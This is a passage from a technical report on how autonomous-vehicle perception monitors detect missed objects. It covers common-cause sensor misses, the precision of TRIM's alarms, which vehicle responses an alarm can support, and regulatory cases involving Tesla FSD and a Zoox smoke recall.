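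| Smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Everything involved in a failed test is faulty | 84.9% | 89.1% |

(The paper's text calls 96.7% the overall accuracy of the first method, but its table shows that this figure covers only the lists of obstacles and not the programs that produced them.)

The learned method was the best at identifying faults but the worst of these three at detecting them, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. It also missed about a third of the individual faults (67% recall, 85% precision). The simplest rule may be better for a car that only has to decide whether to slow down, since that decision doesn't depend on which source is wrong. Identifying the faulty source is more useful to engineers who want to repair it.

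In theory, the Apollo system could identify up to three simultaneous faults with certainty if the comparisons were reliable, as defined above. But the method that looks for the smallest set of faults allowed for comparisons that pass despite a fault, and under that assumption the system isn't guaranteed to identify even one.

In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The camera and LiDAR detectors both missed it, but the radar reported it, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

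The alarm stopped for a few metres as the car approached, because the deer had left the radar's field of view and neither of the two remaining sources detected it. A vehicle should therefore keep responding for a while after such an alarm ends. A different algorithm can also matter as much as a different sensor. The LiDAR probably received light from the deer, but its neural detector didn't report an obstacle. A geometric check such as Depth Clustering might have found the deer in the same data, because it doesn't need to recognise the animal.

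Other road users could also provide detections for comparison. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose comparing the object lists produced by nearby vehicles and roadside sensors, but they present only a concept and a planned simulation, without results.

### Misses with a shared cause

A second source helps only to the extent that it detects objects the first one misses. Suppose a camera detector and a LiDAR check each miss 1% of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01% of objects (1% of 1%). If instead a tenth of each source's misses have a shared cause that makes both miss the same object, both miss 0.1% of objects for that reason. The remaining misses, 0.9% for each source, coincide by chance for another 0.008% of objects. The total is about 0.11%, or eleven times the rate for independent misses.

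With p for the miss rate of each source and β for the share of misses with a common cause, the rate at which both miss an object is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |

Adding a third source that also misses 1% of objects would hardly help if the same cause affected it. With β at 10%, the rate at which all sources miss the same object would fall only from 0.11% to 0.10%. A source unaffected by that cause would lower the rate more.

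Fog can cause both cameras and LiDAR to miss an object, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. Two neural detectors trained on recordings of the same streets may both miss the kinds of object that those recordings lack. Shared training images probably also explain why the second person detector in the body-part experiments helped so little. Even a geometric LiDAR check shares parts with the main system, such as the clock and the estimate of the car's position.

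Measuring β takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 objects, the expected number that both sources miss is one if their misses are independent and about eleven if a tenth of the misses have a common cause. A test with a few hundred objects could not distinguish these cases, especially if many of the objects came from the same drive. The test also needs ground truth from another source, since the two outputs still agree when both miss an object.

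### Spray, steam, slopes and branches

A check that reacts to anything solid can also react to harmless things. Water thrown up by a lorry or steam from a manhole can reflect laser light, and the resulting points may look like an obstacle on the road. The safety layer could wait until an obstacle appears in three successive scans, which would filter out brief splashes but not a steady plume of steam. At ten scans per second, this adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. Radar waves pass through water droplets much better than laser light does, so a radar could help distinguish steam from a wall.

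Slopes are difficult because the algorithm recognises an obstacle by how steeply the surface rises. A garage ramp with a 20% gradient rises at 11.3°, so with a threshold of 10° the algorithm would classify the whole ramp as an obstacle. A threshold of 15° would avoid this, but the algorithm would then classify an object with a surface sloping at 12° as road.

An overhanging branch is solid but harmless if the car fits underneath, so the check has to ignore points above the car's roof. This rule can cause a miss when the road rises. Suppose the road climbs 2 metres over the next 40 metres, and a branch at the end of that stretch is 3.5 metres above the car's present level. The check would ignore the branch because it seems high enough to pass under, but it is only 1.5 metres above the road.

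Bansal and colleagues found that the safety layer caused some unnecessary braking in their simulations. It braked slightly more than Apollo alone when the car passed a vehicle in the next lane, but short false detections hardly affected the car's speed. They also say that false detections helped prevent some collisions at high speed, because the car had already slowed down. One simulated drive in clear air gives little idea of how often the safety layer would brake unnecessarily behind a lorry on a wet motorway.

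### The case for cameras alone

Some manufacturers would rather rely on cameras, mainly because a LiDAR makes every car more expensive. It also needs cleaning and calibration, and the software must handle disagreements between the sensors. People drive without laser scanners, and spending the money on a better camera detector might prevent more misses. This argument has some support, since a car with only two sources cannot tell from a disagreement which sensor is wrong.

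The car can still slow down without knowing which sensor is wrong. In the calculation above, halving the camera detector's misses would reduce its miss rate from 1% to 0.5%. Adding a LiDAR check that also missed 1% would reduce the share of objects missed by both to 0.11%, even with a tenth of the misses in common. This comparison assumes that the car responds to every alarm from the check, so adding LiDAR is the better option only if false alarms are rare enough for the car to do that.

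A geometric check can also use two cameras. With the stereo pair from the previous section, a one-pixel error in matching the images changes the measured distance by about 1.8 metres for an object 30 metres away and by about 7 metres for one 60 metres away. Bansal and colleagues chose LiDAR partly because stereo error grows with the square of the distance, while LiDAR error grows only linearly. They cite an accuracy of 2 centimetres for one common LiDAR model. A stereo check would share more causes of failure with the main detector, because darkness and glare affect both, whereas a LiDAR supplies its own light. Radar is cheaper to add than LiDAR and was the only sensor that revealed the deer, but the alarm stopped because the radar's field of view is narrow.

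## How good are the alarms, and what can a vehicle do with them?

The safety layer in the previous section brakes hard for unreported obstacles, which is practical only if false alarms are rare. AUROC doesn't show what fraction of alarms are correct. Monitor recall and the false-alarm rate aren't enough to calculate that fraction either, because it also depends on how often the detector misses something.

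### How many of TRIM's alarms are right?

Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM, their monitor for a LiDAR detector, on 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a missed road user in the corridor ahead. At 95% monitor recall, TRIM flags 872 of those 918 frames. Its false-alarm rate at that setting is 75.9%, so it also flags 3,872 of the 5,101 frames without such a miss. About 18% of its alarms are therefore correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random.

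| Monitor recall | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of unflagged frames with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% | 4% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% | 7% |
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 11% |

At 95% recall, an alarm from TRIM raises the chance that a frame contains a miss only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers that chance to 4%, but only 21% of frames have no alarm at this setting.

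These figures are slightly optimistic, because Yatbaz and colleagues chose each threshold using the labels of the test frames, but a developer has to choose it beforehand. With the threshold fixed at a probability of 0.5, TRIM's recall over three training runs averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and its false-alarm rate averaged 37%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. A correct alarm may also concern a harmless miss, such as a parked car beside the lane, so fewer than 18% of the alarms call for action.

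### Why rare misses make alarms less reliable

If π is the share of frames with a miss (the base rate), r the monitor recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The ratio of correct to false alarms is the ratio of faulty to sound frames multiplied by r/f, where r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. At 95% recall, TRIM has a false-alarm rate of 75.9%, so r/f is 1.25 and an alarm raises the odds of a miss by only a quarter. The next table applies the formula to lower base rates and adds an imaginary monitor with the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

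| Share of frames with a miss | Alarms that are right, TRIM | Alarms that are right, imaginary monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 15.25% | 18% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 9% |

Even a monitor far better than TRIM would mostly raise false alarms if the detector missed something in only one frame in a thousand. An improved detector therefore makes its monitor's alarms less trustworthy, unless the monitor improves too. (The table assumes that r and f stay the same. In practice they would probably change, since the misses that remain after an improvement are likely to be the difficult ones.)

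### Why successive frames are not separate trials

TRIM's test set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving. At 95% recall, that works out to about 77 false alarms per minute, with two frames evaluated per second. A passenger would experience these as long stretches of alarm, because frames half a second apart show nearly the same street. TRIM also evaluates each frame together with the three before it, so successive evaluations share most of their data.

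Waiting for ten alarms in a row may not filter out false alarms. If a crowded pavement set off the first alarm, it probably set off the other nine as well, and they add almost no evidence of a miss. If the frames were independent, the ten alarms would instead multiply the odds of a miss by 1.25 ten times, raising its probability from 15% to about 63%.

The same dependence affects recall. A monitor that flags half of all faulty frames would almost certainly flag at least one of ten independent ones, but it may flag none of ten frames in which the detector misses the same pedestrian.

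Counting events would measure performance on the road better than counting frames. If the detector misses a pedestrian for ten seconds, that is one event but 20 faulty frames in this dataset. A monitor could flag 19 of those frames and still be useless if the frame it failed to flag was the only one that left time to brake. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the alarm has to come within the first second. Yatbaz and colleagues leave the onset of such events to future work, so it is unknown how early TRIM's alarms come.

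### Judging the vehicle together with its monitor

Guerin and colleagues, whose terms "residual hazard" and "availability cost" appeared in the first section, judge a monitor by what it changes for the whole system. They compare the system with the monitor to the system without it, and consider both its safety and how much of its job it still does. Dario and colleagues use a simpler version that treats each image separately:

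- Safety gain is the share of all images in which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard is the share in which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- Availability cost is the share in which the detector is right and the monitor rejects the image.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without a monitor. For TRIM at 95% recall, the safety gain is 14.5%, the residual hazard is 0.8% and the availability cost is 64.3%.

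Dario and colleagues applied these measures to three monitors for their runway detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw) are within the range for a normal approach. The second measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The third records the range of the detector's activations for correctly detected runways, and rejects detections whose activations fall outside it. The table below shows the results per 1,000 ordinary test images. Its last column is calculated from the others.

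| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct images rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Activations | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

The detector was wrong on 20% of the images, so rejecting images at random would be correct 20% of the time. The first two monitors did little better. All three together rejected 408 images and caught 97 errors, compared with about 82 if the images had been chosen at random. The detector was still wrong on 18% of the images that the monitors accepted.

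Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since the gains of three monitors that rejected images at random would also nearly add up. Dario and colleagues also consider the remaining availability too low for safety-critical systems.

Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it has either a miss or a spurious detection. This is reasonable for an aircraft that calculates its position from the runway's place in the image, since either error spoils the calculation. Most of the wrong images must have contained a miss. Each image shows exactly one runway, so the detector's recall of 0.781 implies a miss in 21.9% of them. This is slightly more than the 20.2% counted as wrong, so the two published figures are slightly inconsistent. Under the strict IoU limit of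 0.7, however, many of these misses may be badly placed boxes. The third monitor, like other box-level checks, can't flag a runway for which the detector reports no box.

Safety gain in this simple form also assumes that rejecting an image removes the danger. An aircraft that rejects an image still has to find the runway by other means or abandon the landing, and a car that rejects a frame with a missed pedestrian is no safer until it acts to avoid hitting her.

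### What each response needs from an alarm

A vehicle can act on more false alarms if its response is milder. The next table gives rough estimates. It assumes that each false alarm lasts one second and triggers the response once, except that a second look takes one frame. The middle column is a guess at what passengers and other traffic would tolerate.

| Response | Unnecessary responses one might accept | Highest false-alarm rate |
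|---|---|---|
| Look again | Every other frame | 50% |
| Lengthen the following distance | One a minute | 1.7% |
| Slow down a little | One every five minutes | 0.3% |
| Hand over to a person | One in ten hours | 0.003% |
| Brake to a stop | One in 1,000 hours | 0.00003% |

Other guesses would change these limits, but even if the limits were a hundred times looser, TRIM would still raise far too many false alarms to be used for handing over or stopping. Its false-alarm rate is 24% when it catches only half of the faulty frames. KGFP, the monitor for missed people, had a false-alarm rate of 5% at the threshold its developers chose. On these assumptions, that rate would also be low enough only for a second look.

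**Looking again** takes only computing time. The vehicle can run the detector at a higher resolution or use a slower, better model. But an alarm saves time over rechecking every frame only if the monitor leaves many frames unflagged. At 95% recall, TRIM would trigger a second look in 79% of frames, which saves little. At 50% recall, it would do so in 28%. If the alarm gives no location, the vehicle must also search the whole frame again, unless something else narrows the search. The planner-based method of Pham Cong and colleagues could do this, because it selects the places where an unseen object would change the car's behaviour.

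**Slowing down** works even when the alarm doesn't locate the missed object, because a lower speed helps wherever the object is. The car in the earlier example has one second to detect the pedestrian at 50 km/h, about 1.8 seconds at 40 km/h and about 2.9 at 30 km/h. But gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds to slow the car from 50 to 40 km/h, so the alarm has to come early.

**Lengthening the following distance** gives the car more time to react if the vehicle ahead brakes, and a better view past that vehicle. At 50 km/h, going from a one-second gap to a two-second gap adds 14 metres. This response works only if the detector has found the vehicle ahead, because the planner can't keep its distance from a vehicle that the detector has missed.

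**Handing over** to the driver takes far too long to protect a single missed pedestrian. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 50 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in that time, and it would reach the pedestrian in about two seconds. Handing over therefore suits lasting problems, such as fog, and it requires someone able to take over.

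That person may not be ready. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Tesla's driving software engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the software was active at impact.

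**Stopping** requires the most information from an alarm. The car needs the object's distance to brake only as hard as necessary. It must also confirm that the hard shoulder is clear before pulling over, and an alarm about the whole frame doesn't show whether the missed pedestrian is standing there. Without her position, the car can't steer round her either. The LiDAR check in the previous section can control the brakes directly because it gives the position and distance of each obstacle.

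A location is therefore very useful, but the false-alarm rate still needs to be low. Whether a vehicle should respond to an alarm depends on how the benefit of responding to a real miss compares with the harm of an unnecessary response. At 95% recall, TRIM raises 4.4 false alarms for each correct one, so responding to its alarms is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 4.4 times the harm. Among the frames without an alarm, there are 27 sound ones for each faulty one, so if the benefit is more than 27 times the harm, the vehicle should respond to every frame, even without an alarm. TRIM's alarms should change what the vehicle does only if the ratio of benefit to harm is between 4.4 and 27.

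### Monitoring the conditions

A vehicle can also monitor whether conditions allow it to see properly. Fog and low sun last for many frames and affect a large part of the image, so an alarm about them doesn't need to include a location. Developers can test such a monitor in known fog without labelling every object.

Dario and colleagues tested their image-property monitor in this role. They used software to apply five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths, to the 2,212 test images. The table shows four of the fifteen results, as shares of all images.

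| Corruption | Detector wrong | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

In heavy noise the monitor rejected every image, which is sensible because the detector was wrong on four out of five. In heavy fog it caught nearly all the errors, but also rejected nearly all of the 71% of images the detector got right. Dario and colleagues find these false rejections acceptable because such conditions are rare. Frosted blur is more dangerous, since the detector made almost twice as many errors as on clean images and the monitor let most of them through. This blur apparently leaves brightness and the other three properties within their usual ranges.

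Developers also have to define the conditions the system is meant for and check that they can measure them. The conditions for the runway detector include clear daylight, but Dario and colleagues had no weather data, so their first monitor checks only position and attitude. Only 64% of the images in an existing training set complied with the specified approach path, and the team discarded the rest.

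A monitor that checks driving conditions can't replace one that checks for missed objects. At Williston the weather was clear and the road was dry, so a conditions monitor probably wouldn't have raised an alarm.

### The US inquiry into Tesla's degradation detection

The largest public case about this kind of monitor concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected problem as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions. By March 2026 the agency had narrowed the suspected defect to FSD's "degradation detection system", which may fail to detect that the cameras' performance has deteriorated and to warn the driver.

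Tesla introduced that system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the inquiry had by then identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

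Both kinds of monitoring apply to these crashes. The detector missed or lost the vehicles ahead. A working monitor of conditions could have warned the driver without detecting those vehicles, but the warning would have had to come several seconds earlier.

Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the nine incidents don't show how often the problem occurs.

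On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can precede a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026).

The questions that followed amount to a list of what one would want to know about any monitor. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency asks Tesla for the following, among other things:

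- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, overlooked cases and correct silences for two versions of the system, with their thresholds;
- the time from when an obscured view begins until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages;
- any changes since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and what they did to the number of overlooked cases;
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

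The last two requests concern the same trade-off as Uber's one-second braking delay, in which a measure against false alarms also weakens the response to real hazards. The agency is trying to find out whether that happened here. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026, and in October Digital Trends still described the inquiry as under way. An engineering analysis is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

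### Zoox's recall over heavy smoke

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its software has to recognise poor visibility and respond by itself. On 20 June 2026, an empty vehicle operated by Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, came upon heavy smoke that hid the scene of a fire. Firefighters had not yet closed the road with cones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas.

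Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles because it may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. As an interim measure, the company strengthened its procedures for keeping vehicles away from fires. On 15 July it released an update that improves smoke detection. Zoox says it has found no other event of this kind. The company doesn't explain in its report why the software failed, so it's unclear whether the vehicle did not recognise the smoke or recognised it too late.

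The incident also shows the limits of stopping as a response. The vehicle stopped inside an emergency scene, where a stationary car can block a fire engine. NHTSA (2026) lists both impeding first responders and crashing as risks of the defect. An alarm before the vehicle reached the smoke would have allowed it to stop outside the scene or take another route.

On 8 July, the day Zoox first reported the recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a pattern of such interference. It called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases.

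### What standards and rules require

"Functional insufficiency" is also a central term in ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality. The standard covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, and missed objects are often of this kind. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and keep watching for new problems once the vehicles are on the road. They can reduce the risk by, for example, improving the sensors, restricting where the system may operate or handing control to the driver. The standard describes a process and sets no minimum monitor recall or maximum false-alarm rate, so a developer can comply without a monitor for missed objects if other measures make the risk acceptable.

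UN Regulation No. 157 is more specific about self-monitoring, requiring an automated lane-keeping system to check itself for failures and confirm its performance while it is active. The manufacturer declares how far the sensors can detect objects, and the system must have strategies, such as driving more slowly or returning control to the driver, for conditions that shorten this range. The system therefore has to monitor conditions, much like the Tesla function that NHTSA is examining.

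One self-check the regulation mentions is confirming that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range since the vehicle started. This would reveal a blocked or badly misaligned sensor but not a missed pedestrian, because a detector that found a lorry at full range a minute ago can still miss a pedestrian 30 metres away.
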